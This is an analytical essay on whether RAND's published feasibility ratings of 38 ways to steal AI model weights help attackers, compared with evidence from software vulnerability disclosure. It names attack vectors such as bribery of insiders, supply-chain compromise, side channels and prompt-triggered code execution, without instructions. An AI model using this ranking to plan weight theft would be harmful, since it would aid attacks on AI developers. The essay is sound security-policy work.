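The memo is weaker evidence that the statements caused the programme. Harmouch (2026) attributes al-Qaeda's work on weapons of mass destruction to a longstanding ambition, and bin Laden had declared in 1998 that acquiring them was a religious duty. According to the Long War Journal (2005), Abu Khabab, who later helped direct the programme, had been working independently before the memo. About six weeks before the memo, Sharaf-al-Din (1999) reported in the press that bin Laden's followers had already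 bought germ weapons by post. But the report relied on confessions in an Egyptian military trial, and al-Qaeda's later failures make the purchase hard to believe.

There are other explanations for the timing. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, thought that al-Qaeda became interested after the cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* suggests that frustration with a stalled nuclear programme may have played a part. Pita and Gunaratna suggest that al-Zawahiri may have had in mind a television broadcast from November 1997, in which the American defence secretary, William Cohen, held up a five-pound bag of sugar and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city.

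These accounts are compatible if the memo was about which weapon to pursue. The Long War Journal describes al-Zawahiri as complaining that al-Qaeda had been slow to see the value of chemical and biological weapons, as opposed to nuclear ones. On this reading, al-Qaeda already wanted to kill large numbers of people, and American warnings redirected some of its effort. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) go further in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* and say that American concern prompted the programme, but the memo can't establish that. Redirection alone is still harmful, and it is the more relevant effect here because anyone who wants to steal model weights also has to choose among methods.

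The redirected effort failed. The microbiologist whom al-Qaeda recruited could not obtain a disease-causing strain of anthrax, and al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His successor's laboratory was abandoned after the invasion. Pita and Gunaratna note that producing such a weapon had proved difficult even for military programmes, so the warnings that impressed al-Zawahiri understated the difficulty. The case is therefore evidence that public statements about feasibility can increase the number of attempts or change what attackers attempt, but not that they increase the chance of success.

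### Amateurs and lone professionals

Al-Zawahiri had heard that the weapons were easy to make, but an amateur or a lone professional who reads RAND's table will mostly learn that stealing weights is hard. Most attack vectors have the lowest feasibility rating for both classes of attacker.

One way to test the roadmap claim is to put a rough value on Bostrom's search task by comparing an attacker who picks one of the 38 vectors at random with one who picks the highest-rated vector. The figures below use the midpoint of each rating's band, so a 1 means a 10 percent chance of success, a 2 means 30 percent, and so on up to 90 percent.

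| Attacker class | Average rating | Chance with a random choice | Chance with the highest-rated choice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 1.3 | 17% | 50% | 33 points |
| OC2 | 1.6 | 22% | 70% | 48 points |
| OC3 | 2.7 | 43% | 90% | 47 points |
| OC4 | 3.4 | 59% | 90% | 31 points |
| OC5 | 4.2 | 75% | 90% | 15 points |

The table gives the chances of making progress against an average technology company, not of stealing a model. The last column estimates how much the ranking would help an attacker who is choosing a single method and has no idea which ones work. By that estimate, the lone professional (OC2) would gain the most.

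But a lone professional would already know most of the attacks rated highest for OC2. The two vectors with a 4 are unpatched software and social engineering, which are among the best-known attacks in computing. Someone who would have started with either of them gains nothing from the ranking. Three more vectors have a 3, and two of those, exposed credentials and the expansion of illegitimate access, are also standard. The third is prompt-triggered code execution, which means using a text prompt to make an AI system run code. In 2024, that might have been new to a professional with no experience of AI.

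Lewis and colleagues argue that if the likely attackers are few and sophisticated, defenders can share information that is easy to rediscover, because those attackers have it or will soon find it. If there are many unsophisticated attackers, sharing even an easy insight may give most of them something they would never have found alone. This is a good general objection to the claim that attackers already know such information, but a lack of insight does not seem to be the main obstacle in most of RAND's table. RAND defined success as depending on the target's weakness and the attacker's ability and willingness, not on whether the attacker has thought of the method. A rating of 1 for an amateur therefore mostly reflects a lack of money, skill, access or nerve, which reading the table would not provide.

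Lewis and colleagues also warn that information is especially hazardous when it can substitute for a resource attackers lack. A rating can't do that for an amateur, though working instructions or ready-made tools could.

The roadmap claim is slightly stronger for RAND's second report. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that human intelligence threats, along with weaknesses in a company's staff and procedures, were highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. In the table for weights, bribery and extortion score only 1 for both OC1 and OC2. The difference makes sense because an idea is much easier to give away than a set of weights. An amateur could take some encouragement from the second report, but it is already well known that people talk about their work.

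### Criminal groups and insiders

Redirection seems most plausible for OC3. Thirteen vectors are rated 4 or 5 for this class. Five are forms of conventional computer intrusion, which criminal groups know well. Of the other eight, three are specific to AI, two involve suppliers, two are bribery and extortion, and one involves placing portable devices on the premises.

A gang that has always relied on stolen passwords might find that a well-defended AI developer has blocked that route. It could learn from the table that experts gave several AI-specific and supply-chain vectors a 4, the same rating as exposed credentials, and that the ratings for bribery and extortion rise at least as much as any others between OC2 and OC3. If the gang had never considered AI software or the developer's staff as a way in, it might now do so.

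The table would narrow an attacker's search but leave a lot to work out. Eleven vectors share the rating of 4, and the table doesn't show which of them to try. Each rating also describes the most capable actor in its class, so an ordinary gang that applied the ratings to itself would overestimate its chances. Lewis and colleagues suggest judging a piece of information by how hard the rest of the puzzle is, and they consider the hardest pieces the most hazardous. In a bribery attempt, a rating of 4 would not help with hard parts such as finding a suitable employee and avoiding discovery.

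An attacker would also learn less from the earlier table's five AI-specific rows now than in 2024, because a fuller public source exists. *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, 2026) identifies 31 classes of weakness in generative AI systems.

For a disgruntled employee, the most useful part of RAND's report may be outside the table. The report lists the protective measures a company should have at each security level, including monitoring for insider threats. An AI researcher may know little about security, but can compare this list with what their employer does. Outsiders have to guess what the employer does, so they learn less from the list. However, the employee's main advantage is access, which they had before RAND published the report.

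RAND could not undo any of this by withdrawing the table now. Other organisations have repeated parts of the report, including the law firm Hogan Lovells, which set out all nine categories of attack in *Picking AI's Brain*. Bostrom and Lewis et al. both warn that late attempts at secrecy tend to draw attention to what they are meant to hide. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it.

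### States

The most capable states would probably learn very little about methods from the table. RAND notes that states have developed new kinds of attack years or even decades before anyone else discovered them, so a state that has done this knows more than RAND could have published.

A state might still learn something about its opponents. Nine vectors are rated 3 or lower for OC5. If a state has quietly made one of them reliable, the low rating suggests that Western experts underestimate it and that companies may not be looking for it. Lewis and colleagues describe a state that drew this kind of inference. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan concluded that they must consider such weapons useful and went on to develop its own.

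Two things limit what a state could infer from a low rating. First, a 2 might reflect a state's unwillingness to take the risk rather than the difficulty of the attack. Second, a 2 is generally enough for RAND to list a vector among those to defend against at the matching security level. Only a 1 leaves it off, and the only 1 in the two state columns is for military takeover. A company that follows RAND's advice on stopping states would therefore not ignore a vector because of its low rating.

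RAND says that systems meant to resist only weaker attackers, such as criminals and insiders, do not need the specific measures against attacks that are feasible only for states. For example, protection against the simplest attacks using leaked electronic emissions first appears at SL4. A state that knew a company was aiming for SL3 could use the table to guess what the company had left out. The guess would be imperfect because RAND also used expert judgement to set the levels, and because general precautions such as guards and inspections protect against many kinds of attack.

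Less capable states are the harder case. Nevo and colleagues remark that even some senior security experts don't know about certain offensive tools or assume they are infeasible, especially tools that belong to highly resourced states. If senior defenders can learn something from the table, so can an attacker who knows no more than they do, which makes it harder to defend publication by saying that the table contains nothing new.

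The best answer, that the attackers who could use these tools already have them, is plausible for the handful of operations in OC5 but less convincing for OC4, which includes many foreign intelligence agencies of varying skill. An agency with money and legal cover might learn from the table that a method it had dismissed works well for the leaders. For example, candidate placement, which means getting one's own person hired by the target, is rated much higher for OC5 than for OC4. A middling agency might conclude that its attempts would go better with more time and money. It would then be in the Goldilocks zone, able to use the information but not to have produced it. How much such an agency would gain is a guess, but as in the invented example above, even a small gain for states could matter a great deal.

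### When ratings of an average company reveal more

The best protection against misuse of the table is that its ratings describe an average technology company. A leading AI developer should have stronger defences and may have a different order of weaknesses. To reach SL2, RAND advises dealing with the most common vectors first, for example by enforcing rules on email, passwords and multifactor authentication. A developer that follows this advice lowers its risk most in the rows where the average company is weakest. An attacker who trusted the public ranking would then start with the defences the developer had worked hardest on.

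This protection is weaker for problems that ordinary security spending does little to reduce. Better passwords don't make an employee less open to bribery or extortion, and RAND describes insiders as one of the biggest remaining risks for a system at SL2. In those rows of the table, a leading developer may be closer to the average company than its security budget suggests.

The table is also more useful to an attacker who can combine it with facts about a particular developer. Insiders have such facts, and developers sometimes publish them. RAND notes that AI companies have adopted voluntary safety policies whose levels often specify which attackers a model must be secure against. If a company announces that it is protecting a model against criminals but not yet against states, a state knows which column of the table to read. The announcement and the table together may suggest which defences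 that company lacks, even though neither reveals much alone.

The most specific information in RAND's report is in its summary, not its ratings: a list of eight urgent priorities that leading AI developers had "not yet comprehensively implemented", including insider threat programmes and cutting the number of people with access to the weights. Only a few companies were at the frontier in 2024, so an attacker could treat this as a fair description of most of them. It was more useful than anything in the table about an average company, but more likely to go out of date. RAND thought developers could carry out most of the eight within about a year, so someone who reads the list in late 2026 may be planning to exploit gaps that have since closed.

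## What do defenders and policymakers gain from a public table?

Each AI developer builds its own threat model, an account of who might attack it and how, and keeps most of it private. RAND accepts that companies can't responsibly share all the details. But a company that misjudges the threat to a dangerous AI model may hurt everyone else, unlike a mistake about an ordinary trade secret, which mainly hurts the company itself. Nevo gave VentureBeat the example of biological weapons when RAND published an interim version of the report in 2023. Nevo also argues in the policy proposal *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that market forces won't solve the problem alone.

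The best-known general security standard in America, the Cybersecurity Framework from the federal agency NIST, lets each organisation define its own requirements. RAND argues that without some other yardstick, organisations can reach "wildly different conceptions" of what it takes to stop the same attacker. A developer may promise to protect a dangerous model from criminals, but a legislator who reads the promise can't tell whether the developer's measures would do that. RAND wanted companies and outsiders to share an understanding of "how an organization's security measures translate into actual security". Brass-Gershovich and colleagues stated the same goal for the second report.

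This is a good argument for a common scale, but a common scale doesn't obviously require 190 public ratings. RAND had two uses for the ratings themselves: helping to decide which protective measures belong at each security level, and letting security teams compare their own estimates with those of other experts.

### How ratings became requirements

As a starting rule, RAND found the lowest attacker class rated above 1 for each attack vector and put the measures against that vector in the security level with the same number. Each level includes all measures from the levels below it, so a measure introduced at SL3 also applies at SL4 and SL5.

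Side-channel attacks show how this works, and where RAND departed from it.

| | OC1 and SL1 | OC2 and SL2 | OC3 and SL3 | OC4 and SL4 | OC5 and SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Measures aimed at side channels | None | None | None | Protection against the simplest attacks on leaked emissions | Advanced protection, such as added noise and time delays |

The rating first rises above 1 at OC4, so under the rule every measure against side channels belongs in SL4. RAND put only the basic protection there and kept the advanced measures for SL5. It made such adjustments over several rounds of consulting experts, and says the levels reflect the experts' judgement rather than following directly from the ratings.

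Some requirements depend little on the ratings. RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, and those numbers can't be derived from any combination of ratings. A rating can also lack a matching requirement. The rule assigns military takeover to SL5, but RAND's summary of SL5 lists more guards and no measure that would stop an army.

The rule puts 10 of the table's 38 vectors in SL1, five in SL2, 14 in SL3, eight in SL4 and one in SL5. It treats a 2 and a 5 alike, so it needs only the point at which each vector becomes feasible, not all 190 ratings. That makes the boundary between 1 and 2 very important. Five of the eight SL4 vectors have a rating of 2 at that level. If the experts had settled on a 1 for those five, the rule would have moved the measures against them to SL5, and a company aiming for SL4 could have left those measures out.

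The rule also limits what secrecy could achieve. If RAND had published the levels without the table, readers could still have worked out from the measures roughly where each kind of attack becomes feasible. Withholding the table would mainly have hidden finer differences, such as whether a vector rates a 2 or a 4 for criminals.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues used a more formal check for the second report. For a workshop in May 2025, they asked 20 experts for yes-or-no judgements on whether attacks were feasible and whether defences could mitigate them, then converted the combined answers to a five-point scale. They compared the attackers' perceived capability with the perceived strength of the defences to produce "gap scores", which helped them find levels that were too weak or too strong. A 3 probably means that about half the experts thought an attack feasible, not that the attack would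 succeed about half the time, which matters when comparing ratings across the two reports.

### Who uses the levels, and who uses the ratings

Google has adopted the levels most explicitly. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends a security level for each dangerous capability. It recommends SL3 for a model that substantially accelerates AI development, and SL4 for one that could fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI. For models that could greatly assist weapons development, cyberattacks or large-scale manipulation, it recommends Google's own "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

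However, Google says in a footnote that it is adopting RAND's goals but not the concrete measures, and it quotes RAND's warning that the measures are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". So Google uses RAND's definition of each level, which RAND could have written without rating anything. The ratings helped RAND develop the measures, which Google sets aside.

Anthropic has changed how it uses the levels. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, examines the version of the company's safety policy that took effect in February 2026. Anthropic had previously said it would reach SL4 itself once its models became capable enough, with an escape clause in case competitors did not do the same. In the new version, it instead recommends SL4 for the whole industry, while keeping its existing protections.

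Other developers seldom mention RAND. The evaluation organisation METR compared the published policies of 12 companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and 11 of them covered the security of model weights. In the passages on weight security that METR quotes, only Google DeepMind and the start-up Magic name RAND. Magic plans to base its measures on RAND's recommendations if its models become proficient in dangerous areas. Microsoft's passage does not credit RAND, but it promises to protect high-risk models against "most cybercrime groups and insider threats", which is close to RAND's definition of SL3. The legal texts in the same comparison are more general. For example, the passage from the European Union's code of practice asks for "adequate" cybersecurity without naming a level.

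The levels have had more influence on standards work. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from leading AI developers, wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, by the Institute for Security and Technology, traces the five levels to RAND's 38 vectors and feasibility estimates. But the task force's first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), uses RAND's definition of OC5 to describe the threat and bases its controls on a NIST catalogue that government agencies already use. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) also cites RAND's levels, but recommends NIST's standards as the general baseline for protecting weights.

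Outside commentators use the levels to grade developers. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an article on the security of AI models inside companies, puts leading developers at roughly SL3, meaning they could stop criminals and insiders but not states.

All of these uses depend on the levels, and none cites a rating from the table. This suggests that RAND could have achieved much of its aim with policymakers by publishing the levels alone. The evidence is weaker for security teams, because a team that compared its own estimates with RAND's, as RAND intended, would have no reason to announce it. Still, whether publishing the table reduces theft depends heavily on how many developers improve their defences because of it. Companies have adopted RAND's labels, but the public record doesn't show that a rating led any of them to change a defence.

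### What a public table lets outsiders check

Shared definitions already make some criticism possible without the table. Because SL4 is publicly defined, Williams and Freund could say exactly what Anthropic had weakened, namely its commitment to future protection against theft by states. The table becomes useful when an outsider wants to test whether a company has reached the level it claims.

If a company states that its weights are safe from criminal groups and insiders, an auditor could look up the 29 feasible vectors in the OC3 column and ask what the company does about each one. An answer that covers only passwords and software updates leaves out bribery, which RAND rates 4 for that class. An auditor could also work from RAND's list of measures, but Google expects the best measures to change, so it has a reasonable case for declining to treat that list as binding. As companies get more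 freedom to choose their own measures, outsiders have more need for a list of the attacks those measures should stop.

Google's Security Level 2+ is a good test of a public table's value. RAND's SL2 does not cover insiders, and the table shows what else a company must deal with to stop OC3. Google's examples of extra measures include dedicated insider-risk teams, background checks, isolated environments for untrusted inputs and round-the-clock incident response. None specifically concerns suppliers, although RAND gives two supplier vectors at least a 4 for OC3. Google may have a good answer, since it says its list is only illustrative and SL2 already includes a review of suppliers' security. But a reader without the ratings would have less reason to ask about suppliers. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside assessment, welcomes the new level but criticizes the framework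 for still relying on Google's own judgement, with little external accountability.

Publication also lets outsiders find mistakes. If RAND had kept the table secret, only the experts it consulted could have noticed that its count of state-only vectors is off by one, or that its rating for model distillation now looks too low. A correction matters most when it moves a rating across the boundary between 1 and 2, because that can change which companies need a defence.

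A public table also lets readers judge when it is out of date. *The AI Security Landscape*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, reports that AI agents can now perform complex cybersecurity tasks on their own. If such agents let an amateur do what used to require a professional, some of the 1s in the OC1 column should become 2s, and the measures against those attacks should move down to SL1. Readers need the table to check which rows this affects, because the levels list only the measures and not the estimates behind them.

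These benefits depend on someone checking a company's defences against 29 vectors, and few outsiders know enough about those defences to do it. An auditor with inside access could, but RAND could give an auditor the table privately. There is a stronger case for publishing the table so that people can challenge the ratings, because RAND can't know in advance who will spot a mistake.

### Could the ratings mislead defenders?

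The companies with the most valuable weights may learn the least from the table. Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's chief information security officer, told VentureBeat before RAND's final report appeared that he spent almost half his time protecting the file that holds the weights. A team like his probably already knows most of the attack vectors. Smaller developers and government officials have more to learn, but the developers' weights are less valuable and the officials have none to protect. But even an expert team may not know everything states can do, and the rows for attacks that are feasible only for states might help with that.

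A more serious worry is that the ratings could make defences worse. A single digit looks more certain than the opinions behind it, especially when it rates a state, and the experts were just as divided over what RAND should require at SL4 and SL5. If the SL3 measures are enough, as some thought, the extra measures at SL4 and SL5 waste money and slow research. If nothing would stop a leading state, as others thought, a company that reaches SL5 may trust its defences too much. A compromise could leave a company with a plan that neither group would recommend.

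Disagreement among experts over the ratings is a better reason to publish the range of answers for each cell than to publish nothing, although attackers might also be interested in where defenders disagree. A security team without the ratings still has to decide how capable states are, and it may hold an extreme view without knowing that other experts disagree.

Box-ticking is another danger. RAND warned that a prescriptive framework can draw attention away from an organisation's particular needs and towards a fixed set of requirements. This problem comes mostly from the lists of measures. A company can't tick off a rating, and the ratings can help it set priorities. The rule for assigning measures treats an attack with a 30 percent chance of success like one with a 90 percent chance, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues deliberately leave companies to decide what comes first within each level.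 A company with the full table can start with the attacks most likely to work, then adjust for its own circumstances. This is the best argument for publishing all 190 ratings and not just the point at which each vector becomes feasible. But an attacker would also use these finer differences to choose a method.

Old ratings can reassure people who should be worried. The table gives 23 of the 38 vectors a 1 for OC2, the lone professional. A small developer that worries only about lone hackers might ignore all 23 in late 2026, even if AI tools have since made some of them feasible. RAND warned that the feasibility of some attacks might change substantially over time, but people who see only a copied table or a summary may miss the warning.

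The levels depend on the same estimates, so they would have aged even if the table had been kept secret. When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the framework in July 2026, they carried over the measures from the 2024 levels by default, so judgements from 2024 still shape RAND's current advice. A public table at least lets readers see which of those judgements need review, though companies will keep relying on the old ones until someone publishes new ratings.

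## What does the record of software vulnerability disclosure show?

It is hard to tell whether RAND's table led any company to improve its defences or helped anyone attack one. There is better evidence on the effects of publishing software flaws. Security researchers have argued for decades over whether to do it, and several teams have counted the attacks and fixes that followed publication.

### From secrecy to deadlines

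In the early years of commercial software, people who found a flaw usually reported it privately, and the vendor decided when, or whether, to fix it. Researchers who lost patience began posting the details on public mailing lists such as Bugtraq, often before a patch existed. Some also posted exploits, code that takes advantage of a flaw. Supporters of this practice, called full disclosure, said publicity forced vendors to act, while opponents said it left users defenceless until the vendor released a patch.

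Most of the industry now follows a compromise called coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw first tells whoever can fix it and tells the public later, usually by a set deadline. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for zero-days in widely used software, set the best-known deadline, which gave vendors 90 days. Google (2015) reported that 85 percent of the first 154 fixes met the deadline. By July 2025, according to Project Zero, vendors had fixed 95.5 percent of its reported flaws in time. So vendors can usually meet a deadline, though these figures don't show how fast they would have worked without one.

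In 2021 Project Zero began waiting 30 days after a flaw was patched before publishing the details, to give users time to install the patch. If attackers were already exploiting a flaw, the vendor had only seven days to patch it, though it could ask for three more (Willis, 2021).

Project Zero went further in July 2025, when it began a trial of publicly naming the vendor and product, and giving the deadline, within about a week of reporting a flaw. Willis (2025) explained that a chip maker might fix a driver quickly, but phone makers that use the driver might take months to pass the fix on. An early notice would let the phone makers ask for the fix. He called the notice "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers", because the team would hold back anything it thought would materially help someone find the flaw. In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, the security writer Bruce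 Schneier (2025) said he had "mixed feelings". Project Zero kept the practice going, and its *reporting transparency* page for 3 November 2026 listed several flaws it had reported to Apple four days earlier.

These alerts are a useful precedent for a feasibility table because they disclose that a weakness exists without explaining how to exploit it. However, they are more specific than a feasibility rating, which doesn't identify a product.

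### Why the deadlines are getting shorter

AI has made that separation harder to maintain. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anil Madhavapeddy, a developer whose AI agents found an exploit before the public patch was available "just by knowing roughly what it was about". Project Zero's alerts reveal less than that, so his experience doesn't show that they are unsafe. But it suggests that a vague hint about a particular piece of software is more useful to an attacker now than it was in 2025.

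Project Zero and the AI developer Anthropic both announced new rules in November 2026.

| | Project Zero | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Old deadline | 90 days | 90 days |
| New deadline | 90 days at first, 60 from February 2027, 30 from January 2028 | From January 2027, 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others |
| Wait between patch and full details | None (previously 30 days) | 30 days (previously 45) |

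Silvanovich's *Policy and Disclosure* (2026) explains Project Zero's change. The team was finding several flaws a week in software where it had once found a few a year, and attackers had the same tools. Attackers could also work out a flaw from its patch almost at once, so withholding the details for another 30 days gave users a false sense of secrecy. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives a similar reason, that if one model can find a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too. Anthropic reports seeing this more often but doesn't give a rate.

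The two organisations disagree about whether a flaw's severity should affect the deadline for fixing it. Anthropic gives vendors less time to fix serious flaws. Silvanovich argues against this because severity doesn't change how likely attackers are to find a flaw, only how much damage they can do with it. She is right about that, but the expected loss depends on both, so Anthropic has a reason to set shorter deadlines when the damage would be greater. A single deadline has the advantage of avoiding negotiation, which matters more as the number of reports grows.

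Neither organisation concluded that it should publish immediately. Vendors told Project Zero that a sudden change would expose unfixed flaws to attackers while the vendors were still improving their processes. Anthropic will agree a separate timetable for flaws in software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure. Project Zero has occasionally made exceptions, including for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in processors. The argument for disclosing software flaws quickly therefore depends on someone being able to fix them reasonably soon, and its strongest supporters make allowances when no one can.

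### What happens to attacks after disclosure

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, used honeypots to measure attacks. Honeypots are decoy computers with no legitimate users, so attacks on them are easy to recognise. The data covered nine weeks between November 2002 and December 2003 and came from 14 honeypots run by the Honeynet Project, a security research group, and its affiliates. The researchers matched the traffic against a random sample of 328 catalogued flaws, some of which were still secret during part of that time. They could then compare attacks on flaws that became public with attacks on flaws that stayed secret over the same period.

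Publishing a flaw without a patch was associated with 0.74 more attacks per computer per day. Patching a flaw that had been secret was associated with 0.25 more, probably because the patch revealed the flaw. On average, the first attack came 40 days after publication if there was no patch and 16 days after if there was one. Silvanovich's worry about patches is therefore not new, although AI has cut the delay before an attack from weeks to almost nothing.

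The sizes of these effects are not reliable. Attackers used only 44 of the 328 flaws. When the team controlled for the individual flaw, the location of the honeypot and the date, the estimated effect of publishing fell from 0.74 to 0.11 attacks a day. For patches to flaws that were already public, the estimate changed direction from one model to the next. Attacks fell by 0.48 a day in the simple comparison, rose by 0.17 in the controlled one, and fell again in a model that also allowed for the time since publication. The finding that published flaws without a patch drew more attacks than secret ones, at least at first, did hold up.

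*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) used far more data, with 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 companies. The alerts came from 2006 and 2007, according to Bhattacharya's course summary of the study. The paper compared flaws that went through full disclosure with flaws whose finders had first privately told a vendor or security company.

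Full disclosure made attacks start sooner and reach more companies. It also raised the risk, on any given day, that a company would suffer its first attack through a given flaw. But the total number of attacks was about the same as under limited disclosure, because attacks on fully disclosed flaws ended sooner. In a summary on the LSE's business blog, the two researchers argued that attackers gave up earlier because companies had adopted countermeasures earlier. They therefore declined to conclude that limited disclosure is better.

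Their explanation is plausible, but they inferred it from the timing of the attacks. Attackers might also have stopped because they had already reached the easiest victims. Equal numbers of attacks can also do unequal harm, since an attack is more likely to succeed before a company has any protection than after. The finders chose how to disclose each flaw, so the two groups of flaws may have differed in ways that statistical controls missed.

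An earlier study by the same researchers, *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (Ransbotham and Mitra, 2013), supports the main pattern. It also used alerts from 960 companies and found that immediate disclosure sped attacks up but slightly reduced their number. Full disclosure mostly changes when attacks happen and which companies they reach, and neither study suggests that it causes a large overall increase in attacks.

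Mitra and Ransbotham found in 2015 that full disclosure had a larger effect when there were many other new flaws to deal with. They suggested that attackers may deliberately concentrate on these busy periods, when security staff are stretched. If so, attackers use public information to find where defenders are weakest, as well as to learn how to attack, which is more worrying for anyone who publishes a ranking.

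There is also some evidence that telling defenders first can work. Some companies pay researchers for the flaws they find, then pass the information to the vendor and to their own customers. In *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?*, Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey examined two years of alerts and found that flaws disclosed through such markets had fewer attempted attacks, and that the attacks spread less widely, even though critics had feared the information would leak to attackers on the way.

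### What happens to fixes

Supporters of disclosure mainly argue that it makes vendors fix flaws faster. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, tested this with records from CERT/CC, an American centre that passes reports of flaws to vendors, and from the security website SecurityFocus. They found that disclosure made a vendor that had not yet patched a flaw nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

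That is a large effect, and it fits the later experience of Project Zero. But a patch doesn't protect users until they install it, and the honeypot study suggests that attackers in 2003 expected many users to be slow to do so. Disclosure also affects which flaws a vendor fixes. The vendors that Project Zero consulted in 2026 warned that a very short deadline would lead them to fix the flaws the team reported before more severe flaws reported by others. Some might also decide they could not meet the deadline and stop trying.

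### How long flaws stay secret

Disclosure does less harm if attackers would soon have found the flaw anyway. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 RAND report by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, examined how soon that happens, using a private group's data on more than 200 zero-day exploits it had developed or acquired over 14 years. The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average before the underlying flaw became public. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed only about 5.7 percent of the flaws.

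At that rate, the chance that someone else finds a flaw and makes it public during a 90-day embargo is only about 1.4 percent. This gives some support to keeping flaws secret, since attackers would often not have found the same flaw soon. It also suggests that publishing the details before a patch is harmful.

But the true rate of rediscovery was probably higher. Ablon and Bogart could see when someone else disclosed a flaw, but not when a foreign intelligence service found it and kept it secret. Their data also came from a single group of specialists, who may have found flaws that were harder to spot than most.

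AI may have made this estimate out of date. If the rediscovery rate rose to, for illustration, 50 percent a year, the chance of rediscovery would be about 16 percent within 90 days and 6 percent within 30 days. Anthropic and Project Zero have shortened their deadlines because they think the rate has risen, and a much smaller rise than this would make a 90-day wait look long.

### Public scores for software flaws

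The studies above concern the disclosure of flaws. RAND's ratings are more like public scores of how likely attackers are to exploit a known flaw. Three such scoring schemes are in wide use.

Microsoft started its Exploitability Index in October 2008. With each patch, it estimates how likely someone is to write a working exploit for the flaw soon afterwards, originally within 30 days. FIRST, an international association of security teams, runs the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which covers flaws from all vendors. Each day FIRST publishes the estimated probability that attackers will exploit each catalogued flaw in the next 30 days. Since November 2021, the American cybersecurity agency CISA has published the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which lists flaws that attackers have already used. CISA created the catalogue together with an order that federal civilian agencies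 fix each listed flaw by a set date.

The case for these schemes is that security teams have too much to fix. Researchers publish tens of thousands of flaws a year, and attackers use few of them. The Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction* analyzed flaws published since 2017 and found signs of use in real attacks for only 3.7 percent. A team that can identify those flaws early can postpone fixing many of the others.

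The scores are open to the same objection as RAND's table. An attacker can take a high score as a sign that a vulnerability is worth exploiting, and a low score as a sign that defenders will be slow to patch it. The scores would then narrow the attacker's search, which is the risk Bostrom warned about.

This risk seems modest for software. A ranking saves defenders more effort than it saves attackers, because a defender may have to choose among thousands of flaws while an attacker needs only one that works. Microsoft publishes each score with a patch, so defenders can act on both at once. Attackers can study the patch themselves and see which flaws have public exploit code, which is a more practical guide than a score. At least one attacker is already using each flaw in CISA's catalogue, although the listing may still alert others.

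Cyentia's figures give a rough idea of how much more useful code might be. Public exploit code existed for 6.5 percent of the flaws, and 1.3 percent had both public code and signs of real attacks. So attackers used about 20 percent of the flaws with public code, compared with about 2.6 percent of the rest. But nearly two-thirds of the flaws that attackers used had no public code, so many attackers either wrote their own or obtained it privately. The comparison exaggerates the effect of publishing code, because researchers and attackers both focus on the same important flaws, and some researchers write code because attacks have already begun.

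These figures don't show whether published scores attract attacks. That would be hard to establish, because accurate high scores should be followed by attacks even if no attacker reads them. If attackers exploit 30 percent of the flaws that EPSS scores at 30 percent, the forecast was accurate, but that could be partly because attackers followed it. CISA's catalogue presents a similar problem, because CISA adds flaws that attackers are already exploiting. A convincing test would compare flaws that were alike in every way except their published score, for example because an error had raised some of the scores for a few days.

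These schemes are therefore weak evidence that ratings are safe to publish. Experienced defenders, including a government security agency, judged that the scores would help more than they harmed. They had good reasons, but those reasons apply to lists of thousands of flaws with patches. RAND's table has only 38 rows, so a company gains less from having someone else rank them, and it may not have a ready-made fix for the one ranked first.

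Software scores are also easier to check. After a month, FIRST can compare its 30-day forecasts with what happened to a large number of flaws, and correct its model if the forecasts were wrong. RAND's ratings are estimates of how often rare and mostly secret operations would succeed, so nobody can check a figure like "40 to 60 percent" in the same way.

### Where the analogy breaks down

Project Zero can tell a vendor which flaw to fix and give it 90 days before publishing. RAND could not do that with most rows of its table. A rating of 4 for bribery does not identify a vulnerable employee or company, so RAND had no vendor to warn, and no patch would make the rating false. An embargo would have no natural end, because employees would be just as open to bribery after 90 days. For a row like this, RAND had to decide whether to publish the rating and who should see it, but it had little reason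 to consider how long to wait.

Publishing feasibility ratings is therefore unlikely to cause the best-documented harm of full disclosure. In the software studies, attackers probably moved faster because they received details of a specific flaw they could exploit at once. A feasibility rating contains no such details, and it reveals even less than Project Zero's alerts. Madhavapeddy's agents knew which software to examine, but even the rows in RAND's table that most resemble rumours, the few based on experts' private testimony, name no target.

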